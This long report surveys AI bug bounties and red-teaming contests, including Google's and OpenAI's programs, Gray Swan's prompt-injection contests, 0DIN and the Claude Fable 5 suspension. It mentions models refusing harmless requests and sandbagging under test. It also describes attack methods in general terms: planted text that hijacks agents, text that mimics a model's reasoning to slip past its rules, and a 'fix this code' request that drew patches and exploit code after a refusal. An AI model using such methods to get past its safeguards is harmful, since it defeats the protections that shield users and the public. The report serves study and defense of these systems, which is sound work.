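| Public AI rewards, first year (updated figures) | Over 150 | Over $55,000 | About $370 |
| Live event on language-model products | 35 | Over $87,000 | About $2,500 |
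| Live event in Tokyo, April 2025 | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |

The figures in the first two rows come from Google (2025), and the Tokyo figures come from Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The public average is low largely because most of the reports did not lead to a fix. If only the one in six that did had earned money, the average reward would have been about $2,200, close to that of the first live event.

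The Tokyo average is still more than twice as high. Google invited the participants, so they were probably more skilled than the general public. Its AI products could also do more by 2025, and an agent with access to someone's email and calendar can cause more harm than a chatbot. Google has not published enough detail to show how much each of these factors contributed.

Google paid over $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025, about 5% of its rewards for the year, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. The new AI program accounted for $390,000 of the AI total according to heise online's *Google*, a summary of the company's annual figures, and for $350,000 according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. Either sum is large for a program less than three months old. Excluding the new program and the Tokyo rewards, Google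 paid $100,000 to $140,000 for other AI flaws that year.

When Google launched the new program in October 2025, it said that researchers had so far earned over $430,000 for AI flaws. But the three rows in the table add up to more than $540,000, so Google probably left some of the event rewards out of the October figure.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd. The company's existing security bounty had paid for reports of 409 software flaws since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The new program covers problems that could cause real harm but don't meet the definition of a security flaw. Staff can move reports between the two programs.

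OpenAI named three areas that it would pay for:

- **Agents.** The main target is planted text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The area also covers agents that carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, as well as other actions by agents that could plausibly cause material harm. Testers may attack connections made through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which links models to outside services, but they must follow those services' terms.
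- **Proprietary information.** OpenAI pays for ways to make a model reveal confidential information related to its reasoning, and for flaws that expose other company secrets.
- **Accounts and platform.** This area covers ways to evade a ban, get around controls on automated use, or manipulate the signals that OpenAI uses to decide how far to trust an account.

The third area matters for biological safeguards, which depend partly on account restrictions and bans. A reliable way to evade a ban would weaken those safeguards, and a tester could earn money for reporting it without getting a forbidden answer from the model.

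A flaw must also have a fix that OpenAI can describe in clear steps. Testers may use only their own test accounts as victims, ITPro reported. The maximum reward of $7,500 is for severe problems that a tester can reproduce consistently and reports with clear recommendations, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI decides whether to pay and how much.

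OpenAI's reward for hijacking someone's agent is small by comparison. Google offers up to $20,000 before bonuses for a comparable attack, and Pogorelec reported that OpenAI's security program now has a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product. OpenAI could reduce the gap by moving the most serious hijackings to the security program, but testers can't count on that when deciding where to spend their time.

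OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the public program, giving as examples a model that uses rude language and one that repeats information easily found with a search engine. A jailbreak that gave real help with a pathogen would be much more serious, and OpenAI handles such cases through private campaigns.

When the public program opened, however, no such campaign was taking applications. OpenAI had stopped accepting them for the GPT-5 round six months earlier and did not open the GPT-5.5 round for another four weeks. Someone outside the GPT-5 round who found a serious biological jailbreak in March 2026 could submit it only under a clause that lets OpenAI consider other flaws case by case. That clause requires a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which few jailbreaks have. OpenAI largely fixed this problem for biology in July, when it began accepting applications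 continuously, but it has announced nothing similar for chemistry.

### Reproducing flaws that come and go

Staff usually need to reproduce a reported flaw before they can fix it. Google found this difficult even when a report was well written and included a video. Closely related models can respond differently to the same text, and further training can make a problem disappear and later return. Even with the same model and settings, chance affects the output. When an attack fails, staff can't tell whether the report is wrong, whether they did something differently from the tester, or whether the attack works only about once in a hundred attempts.

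If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If an attack works 1% of the time, a triager who tries it 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, and would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance. OpenAI avoids most of this work by requiring that an agent hijacking succeed at least half the time, since five tries then give a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

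Checking that the success rate is at least half is harder. If OpenAI tried each reported attack ten times and accepted those that worked at least five times, an attack with a true success rate of 50% would pass only about 62% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would still pass about 15% of the time. OpenAI's announcement does not say how many attempts it makes, so a tester whose attack works slightly more than half the time cannot be sure it will qualify.

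The larger drawback is that the threshold can exclude dangerous attacks. If an attacker plants text on a popular web page that 10,000 agents read, an attack that succeeds 2% of the time hijacks 200 of them. The rule makes sense for limiting triage work, but OpenAI could accept a lower success rate for attacks that are easy to spread. OpenAI's other agent categories might cover some of these cases, since they require only plausible and material harm, but the wording is unclear.

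Anthropic's jailbreak bounties avoid much of the problem of reproducing reports because participants use a dedicated route to the model. In 2024, Anthropic could retrieve the original exchanges, so it could confirm that a jailbreak had worked without reproducing it. Google has said it wants to collect more of the technical details needed to reproduce reports, but it has to do so without invading the privacy of ordinary users. Collecting those details is much easier with a few hundred volunteers who have agreed to monitoring.

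### Google's case against paying for jailbreaks

In its review of the program's first year, Google acknowledged that jailbreaks cause harm and that researchers kept asking it to include them, but it gave three reasons for leaving them out.

Google argues that jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. That seems right for a jailbreak that produces rude jokes, but the danger of a biological jailbreak is to people outside the conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI make this impact easier to assess by choosing the questions in advance. Specialists can decide which answers would help someone build a weapon, and a triager then only has to judge whether the model gave them. This works only for harms the developer has anticipated, and it depends on good grading, which Anthropic struggled with in both of its early contests.

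Google's own abuse program also weakens the argument. Under its rules, a way to post enough fake reviews to change a business's rating on Google Maps qualifies as a flaw. The attacker uses the product in his own session and harms other people, and Google was willing to estimate that harm. Pointing out one business with suspicious ratings does not qualify. That distinction resembles the one between a universal jailbreak and a single forbidden answer, so Google already had a workable model for a jailbreak rule. However, Google can observe fake reviews on its own site, while harm from weapons instructions would happen elsewhere and possibly years later.

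Duplicate reports are a more serious problem. Google, like most companies, pays only for the first report of each flaw. Two reports of software bugs usually describe the same flaw if one repair fixes both, but it is much less clear when two jailbreaks are the same. If one tester gets a bread recipe through a story about a baker and another through a story about a miller, they may have found one jailbreak or two.

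The programs that do pay for jailbreaks choose winners in different ways. OpenAI's early rounds offered a single main prize to the first winner, so the company did not have to compare one universal jailbreak with another. Anthropic rewards novel jailbreaks and judges their novelty itself, by hand, which it can do because strong attacks on its classifiers are rare.

A developer could also test for duplicates directly, by retraining its classifier on variations of the first jailbreak and checking whether the second still worked. Anthropic's 2025 test suggests that this would be quick. It could be unfair, though, because thorough retraining might also stop a jailbreak that someone else had found independently, and that person would lose the reward. The developer could reduce this problem by paying everyone whose report arrived before the retraining.

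Duplicates would be far harder to manage in a public program that paid for every jailbreak. Google's main program already receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as it did in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, partly because AI agents now write them, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source program after a surge of automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Those reports concerned ordinary software, but language models can write jailbreaks too, and developers already use them to generate thousands. An open offer to pay for each one would attract a similar surge. This is a good reason to choose participants or require a universal jailbreak, as Anthropic and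 OpenAI do, but not a reason to refuse to pay for jailbreaks altogether.

Google's remaining reason is that a model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, so fully fixing them may be impossible. That is probably true, and Anthropic also expects some attacks to succeed. But a developer can still use a bounty to measure how long skilled people take to find a universal jailbreak, and try to make that time longer. Google accepts a similar goal in its abuse rules, where it says that abuse risks are often inherent to useful features, which need protections against exploitation at scale.

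There are also endless ways to word a planted instruction, but Google still pays for hijackings. This makes sense because a fix outside the model, such as the PIN on the door, can defeat them all. Classifiers are the nearest equivalent for jailbreaks, and Anthropic made a change of this kind when it began checking each reply together with the request. Classifiers offer weaker protection because they have to judge the text and will sometimes be wrong, whereas a door that needs a PIN stays shut however the planted text is worded.

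In October 2025, Google gave a simpler reason. According to SecurityWeek, it said it did not believe that a reward program was the right format for "content-related issues" and asked people to report them through its products. These reports are supposed to include the model, the context and other details, which should make the issues easier to reproduce, but they earn no reward. Someone who had spent 30 hours on a universal jailbreak for Gemini would have little reason to give it to Google, and could get more attention by posting it online.

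### Google's plan for research grants

As a compromise, Google proposed in 2024 to offer grants to chosen researchers to study some kinds of AI flaws outside its bounty, including jailbreaks. It hoped to learn from them how to judge a jailbreak's impact and recognize duplicates. These two problems were among its main reasons for not paying for jailbreaks.

There is little public sign that Google carried out this plan. Its *Vulnerability Research Grant Rules*, as they stood in November 2025, list four kinds of grant, for newly launched products, particularly sensitive products, checks on whether earlier fixes worked, and abuse of product features. None is specifically for jailbreaks. Google could have funded jailbreak research under the last kind, because it tells researchers which products are eligible only after awarding the grant. But it does not appear to have published any results, and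 a year after announcing the plan it kept jailbreaks out of the new AI program.

The grants would have suited the purpose well in some ways. Google pays them whether or not the researcher finds anything, and uses an optional survey about what recipients examined to learn how hard it is to find flaws in each product. A bounty pays nothing for an unsuccessful search, so people who fail have little reason to describe what they tried. However, the grants are small for work on universal jailbreaks. The largest is $3,133.70, or about $63 an hour for the 50 hours Anthropic estimates a skilled person needs. That is about an eighth of the hourly rate Anthropic estimates for a successful participant, but a grant recipient would earn it even after finding nothing.

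## Contests that publish findings, and outside buyers of jailbreaks

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, will pay for a jailbreak of Gemini, though Google itself will not. Mozilla's 0DIN program buys reports of flaws in many companies' models and uses them to build security products. The startup Gray Swan runs contests in which the public attacks several developers' models at once, and it publishes rankings of how well the models resisted. Developers have occasionally been this open themselves, most notably OpenAI, which in August 2025 invited the public to attack a model that anyone could download.

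### OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss-20b

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, meaning anyone could download the trained parameters and run the models without going through OpenAI. The smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, runs on most laptops with 16 GB of memory. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI opened a $500,000 contest the same day to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, hosted on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The prize fund was twenty times the top reward in the biological bounty that OpenAI was running for ChatGPT agent at the time.

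*Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a copy of the contest page saved by one participating team, lists ten prizes of $50,000 from OpenAI. Teams had three weeks to submit up to five findings, each with the prompts, the model's outputs and a way to reproduce them. They could use any method except retraining the model or altering its weights. OpenAI wanted examples of behavior such as deception, sabotage, leaking data and hiding abilities during tests. Its listed themes did not include help with weapons.

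Three of the seven judges worked at OpenAI. The others included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They scored each finding from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth of harm, novelty, reproducibility and methodological insight. Most of these scales measure the quality of the research, so a new and carefully documented flaw that did little harm could outscore a severe but familiar one.

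More than 5,900 people took part and over 600 teams submitted entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). OpenAI had scheduled 16 days for judging. If only one judge read each entry, each judge had about 86 entries to assess, with up to five findings per entry.

Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, was one of the ten winners. It argued that its results showed a need to control the whole agent system built on a model, as well as the model itself. A team that included the MCML researcher Shuo Chen placed in the top 20 for work on bypassing safeguards that depend on a model's reasoning. Nils Durner received an honorable mention for studying sandbagging, in which a model performs worse when it appears to be under test.

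In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, Durner wrote that his favorite entry was by Charles Ye and a teammate. They got past the model's rules by adding text that imitated its reasoning about an invented policy. They then trained a classifier on the model's activations and found that it labeled the added text as the model's own policy reasoning. Their entry went further than most jailbreak reports because it suggested why the attack worked.

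Teams had to keep their findings private only until the deadline, and they described their methods in write-ups on Kaggle. Fifteen teams presented their work at an online workshop in October. OpenAI has published nothing comparable about its four rounds of biological bounties.

### Why openness cost OpenAI less

When a developer hosts a model, keeping a jailbreak secret gives the developer time to adjust its classifiers before many people can use the method. OpenAI could not protect gpt-oss-20b this way because it has no control over downloaded copies. Those copies also run without OpenAI's monitoring or account bans. An attacker with some technical skill can retrain a copy to stop refusing, so a published jailbreak adds little to what that attacker can already do.

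OpenAI therefore had to rely mainly on the model knowing too little to be very dangerous. It filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data. It also retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible and found that the retrained model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk, as Maginative (2025) reported. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, and METR judged that it had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones.

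The contest banned retraining, so it could not show what a determined attacker would do with the weights. OpenAI's own tests are better evidence of that.

Publication still had some drawbacks. Ye's attack also worked on o4-mini, a model whose weights OpenAI had not released, so publishing it helped attackers somewhat against that model too. Companies that build products on gpt-oss-20b may also have to defend their users against published attacks without help from OpenAI. But they would need to know about those attacks anyway, which is a good argument for publishing them.

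### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan opened its Arena, an online platform for attacking AI models, in September 2024. Its spring 2025 contest tested agents that had rules to follow and simulated tools to use. In one scenario, participants tried to make a medical clerk agent reveal another patient's records. They could attack an agent directly in conversation or plant text in the data it read, and planted text succeeded almost five times as often. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest.

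The UK AI Security Institute was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers contributed. An automated system judged entries first, and the institute's staff reviewed appeals by hand, a useful check on grading errors like those participants had complained about in Anthropic's February demo.

Gray Swan also set aside $10,000 for participants who found harmless requests that the agents refused. Anthropic and OpenAI list no similar reward in their jailbreak bounties.

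Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a three-week contest held in late 2025. In most scenarios, a participant had to hijack an agent with planted text and keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize fund | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
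| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Lowest success rate | 1.47% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Highest success rate | 6.49% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The sponsors paid less than $5 per successful attack in both contests. Anthropic's standing bounty pays thousands of dollars for one rare method, whereas the Arena collects many cheaper attacks. The Arena's approach suits the study of hijackings, which can be dangerous even when they rarely succeed.

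On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). Gray Swan called this the "largest-ever prize pool" in its *Latest News*. That may be true of the Arena, but OpenAI had offered more on Kaggle. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI also entered its own model, and the targets were models running in the software that real products use.

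Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots, but attacking an agent takes more technical skill. Gray Swan has responded with beginner challenges and training certificates. It also requires a human to direct any AI agent that a participant uses, and bans people who let one run out of control.

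### Comparing developers

Anthropic's bounty can show whether Claude's safeguards are improving, but not whether they are better than OpenAI's. The Arena tests models from both companies on the same scenarios at the same time. Gray Swan hides the models' names so participants can't target a company they dislike or a model with a reputation for weakness. In the late 2025 contest, it also shuffled the names for each participant.

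CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents such comparisons as a way to help people choose models for their products. The best models are fairly easy to identify. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate both in the late 2025 contest and when Gray Swan tried a selection of successful attacks on every model. The order at the bottom was less stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in the contest by a wide margin, but two other models did worse on the selected attacks.

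These rankings compare models rather than the products people use. Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to turn off any additional classifiers and filters, which made the comparison fairer but excluded the kind of safeguard that Anthropic's biological bounty mainly tests. The attackers also saw the full conversation before planting their text, which a real attacker rarely could. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as upper limits for attacks of this kind and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use.

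### Deciding what to publish

Gray Swan publishes more than developers do, but it withholds most of the working attacks. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks from the spring contest for a benchmark. They planned to keep it as a private leaderboard so that developers could not train their models to pass it. Most of the 19 models they tested broke nearly all of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

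After the late 2025 contest, Gray Swan decided which attacks to release by checking whether they also worked on other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, so publishing an attack on a strong model would endanger users of nearly every other model. Almost none of the attacks that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Gray Swan released 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen but none of the closed models, along with the software for running the tests.

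The organizer also began limiting which attacks it shared with developers. Sponsors of the spring contest received the full set, including attacks on competitors' models. After the late 2025 contest, each company received only attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while the British and American government institutes received everything.

### The judge's customers

Gray Swan's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic proposed the late 2025 contest, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the paper's authors.

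These ties give Gray Swan a reason not to embarrass the companies it ranks. Gray Swan (2025) kept seven of the 22 models in the spring contest anonymous at the developers' request, so nearly a third of the ranking couldn't help anyone choose a model. But it published Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor result even though Google DeepMind was a customer. Since nearly all the major developers are customers, it also has little reason to favor one over another.

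Gray Swan may have more to gain from making every model look vulnerable. It sells Shade, an automated attacker, and Cygnal, a filter that blocks harmful outputs, and trains both on Arena data. There is no sign that this incentive distorted the results, and the attack success rates for the best models are low enough that they would do little to promote these products. Still, the company chooses the scenarios and decides what counts as a success, so it has considerable influence over how vulnerable the models appear.

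In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of safety test results. It said that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. This improves on contests that developers sponsor, but a conflict remains because the companies on the tracker still buy Gray Swan's private services, and Gray Swan developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes its own models.

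### 0DIN's market for jailbreaks

0DIN pays for flaws in models from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It pays up to $500 for low-severity flaws, $2,500 for medium, $5,000 for high and $15,000 for severe. According to 0DIN's *Program Scope*, extracting a closed model's weights earns the top price, but getting a model to produce restricted content earns only $500 to $1,000. Under 0DIN's terms, updated in October 2026, such a jailbreak could rank as high severity, so an unusually good one may earn more.

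Someone who spent 30 hours on a universal jailbreak and sold it to 0DIN for $1,000 would earn about $33 an hour, far less than a successful participant can earn from Anthropic. 0DIN therefore probably attracts mostly jailbreaks that are quick to find.

A researcher can first send 0DIN a short description of the flaw, and 0DIN promises to say within three business days whether it is interested and roughly what it would pay. This reduces the risk of unpaid work for testers who are unsure whether a finding qualifies.

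0DIN also partly addresses Google's worry about duplicates. If two people report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within seven days, they split the reward. For low-severity flaws, the second reporter gets half the usual payment and the third gets a fifth. Duplicates therefore hurt testers less, though this doesn't settle which jailbreaks count as duplicates.

0DIN makes money by using the reports in products for companies that run AI systems. CybersecTools lists three: a scanner that checks a customer's systems for known weaknesses, a regularly updated collection of test attacks, and a tool that detects attacks on a customer's systems. Someone who finds a jailbreak for one chatbot may thus help protect many others.

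After agreeing a contract with the researcher, 0DIN tries to contact the developer whose model has the flaw, but it shares the full details only if the developer opts in. For flaws in applications, 0DIN gives the developer up to 120 days before publishing. For flaws in models, it sets no deadline and publishes once it decides that the flaw no longer matters for mainstream models. A developer could therefore ignore a jailbreak indefinitely without 0DIN making it public. 0DIN's terms don't specify whether its customers may receive a test based on the jailbreak in the meantime.

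### Whether developers act on the findings

One attack, text that imitates a model's own reasoning, is a good test of whether public findings lead to fixes. Zou and colleagues listed it among the common successful attacks of spring 2025, and OpenAI was one of the sponsors that received the data. Ye's team wrote about it on Kaggle that August. In the Arena's late 2025 contest, it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

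OpenAI later trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which found a version of the attack that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). The rate was below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the summer of 2026. The weakness had therefore remained in a new OpenAI model months after outsiders described it, though the versions may have differed in detail. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks in training since GPT-5.3, which probably accounts for much of the improvement.

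The Arena's late 2025 contest also gave OpenAI realistic scenarios and a human standard of comparison for testing GPT-Red. On a replica of the contest, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. About 3.8% of the stronger planted attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. All of these figures come from OpenAI's own tests.

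Gray Swan can check such claims independently by running old attacks on new models. When it did this for Google, 16% of the selected attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference may overstate the progress, because participants had developed some of those attacks specifically against the older model. Developers that receive the data can also train on it, which may improve their models' scores on old attacks more than their resistance to new ones. Gray Swan now holds a new round every few months, so it can test each model against people who are still adapting their attacks.

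## Claude Fable 5: no universal jailbreak found by the bounty, then a government suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, citing more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing that had found no universal jailbreak. On 12 June, after Amazon reported a much narrower jailbreak, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic had to switch the model off for everyone until 1 July. The dispute was mostly about how serious a narrow jailbreak can be, and Anthropic has since proposed a scale for measuring severity. Most of the public technical evidence comes from tests by Anthropic, itself a party to the dispute, or from an expert it consulted.

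### The launch claim

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend important software. The safeguards matter because the model is very good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 out of 16 milestones on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.8, until then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, averaged 5.56.

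Anthropic relied mainly on safety classifiers to keep these abilities from the public. They use the same two-stage design as its newest biological classifiers. When they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. In the ExploitBench runs, the classifiers flagged Fable 5 in 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. This is good evidence that they recognize ordinary hacking, but Anthropic's tests of this kind did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

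At launch, Anthropic reported that the bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". For hacking, the company uses "universal jailbreak" to mean a method that unlocks a wide range of attack abilities. In its biological bounty, participants instead have to get answers to a fixed list of questions.

The bounty's result is limited evidence by itself, because Anthropic usually puts the work on its 2024 prototype at over 3,000 hours, about three times as much as the bounty involved. Outside red-teaming organizations had not found a universal jailbreak on long tasks either, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief first round of testing. An unnamed partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly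 known jailbreak techniques. The institute's progress is the most worrying of these results, because a well-resourced attacker would have more time.

Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive that it could detect attackers before they used one widely. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

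The safeguards also disrupted users by blocking requests. Anthropic said that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption and not a false-positive rate. It is also an average over all users, including the many who never ask about security or biology. Biologists would have had much more disruption, because Anthropic deliberately had Opus 4.8 answer most biology and chemistry questions.

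### Two early claims of success

Shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker who had criticized the 2025 demo, claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. He said he had used several AI agents to prompt the model and obtained useful information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots and what he said were the model's hidden instructions, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

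Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. Pliny had gotten the model to stop refusing, which has long been possible with nearly every language model, but the classifiers are separate and keep working when the model complies. The company also said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere. Opus 4.8 may have written some of the outputs that Fable 5 did not, since it takes over when the classifiers flag a request.

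Anthropic's distinction is sound, and it explains how both accounts could be largely true. For example, Anthropic did not list psychological manipulation among the subjects its new classifiers covered, so only the model's own training could have stopped those answers. But under Anthropic's definition, a jailbreak must also give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack, and here Anthropic alone judged what was meaningful. In its contests, it had at least written rubrics before it saw the answers.

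Hall (2026) reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 0DIN, Mozilla's program for buying jailbreaks, had run its whole catalog of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 on the day of its release and that 11 had worked. In the same test, 91 had worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall called 11 a minimum because the suspension cut the testing short.

This is compatible with Anthropic's bounty result, since the company expected narrow jailbreaks to exist. It is hard to conclude much more from the number, because Hall did not give the size of the catalog, describe what the 11 jailbreaks unlocked, or explain how 0DIN treated answers from Opus 4.8. The last omission matters because so many of the catalog's jailbreaks worked on that model. 0DIN also has a commercial interest, and Hall used the result to promote its scanner for testing AI systems. The sharp fall from 130 to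 11 is more convincing, because 0DIN tested all three models and would gain little by flattering Anthropic.

Anthropic and most press coverage attribute the suspension mainly to Amazon's report. Hall instead blamed Pliny's post. Officials may have considered the post too, since CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions reports from Amazon and another researcher.

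### What Amazon's researchers did

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reports that it is unclear why Amazon tested Fable 5's safeguards or when it first told Anthropic about the results. Amazon's report is private. The most detailed description of it comes from Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic gave her a copy and asked for her opinion. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog.

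Moussouris described the experiment on 14 June in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and some new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to look for security problems in the code, and then to "fix this code". Fable 5 refused the first request but wrote patches in response to the second. Through several manual steps, the researchers then turned the output into scripts that tested whether the patches worked.

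Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the model also produced code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

A repair can help an attacker, as with the online shop that shows one customer another's order. A model that fixes the shop's code adds a check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, which reveals where the flaw was. A good test of the fix would log in as one customer and try to open another's order. An attacker who ran the same test against a shop that had not yet installed the fix would see the order.

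### The suspension

Amazon took its findings to the government on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The timeline below draws on Axios's reporting and Anthropic's account.

| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
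| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about its report |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
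| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide |

The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. President Trump had approved the directive after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

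The government has explained its reasons mainly through unnamed officials and sources. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Sources told Axios that the Amazon report showed how to access parts of Mythos that threatened national security. An administration official said other companies' models did not pose this threat because they did not exceed the bar set by Mythos. CyberScoop also described a concern that foreign adversaries could repeat what American researchers had done.

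Another source told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the report as an isolated problem, and that the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Within about two weeks of the directive, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique, which gives the complaint some support because it shows a fix was possible. But officials wanted the model withdrawn the same day, so Anthropic would have had to build the classifier much faster to satisfy them.

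There may also have been political reasons for the suspension, though these have no bearing on whether the jailbreak was dangerous. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some export restrictions on AI models may be justified, told CyberScoop that the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic" and questioned whether security concerns explained the decision. Kahn reported that an unnamed source had told Axios that Anthropic made matters worse by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat".

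### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's main defense was that Amazon had obtained nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker could not get elsewhere. The company tested other models on the same flaws and found that many less capable ones could identify them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It then tested eight models on the one demonstration of an exploit, and all of them could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

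Other results make this plausible. On CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos 5 succeeded 83.8% of the time and Opus 4.8 78.1%. Mythos 5's lead was much larger on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a flaw into a working attack. Most of what Amazon elicited appears to resemble the CyberGym tasks, which many models do well. But these measurements are also Anthropic's own.

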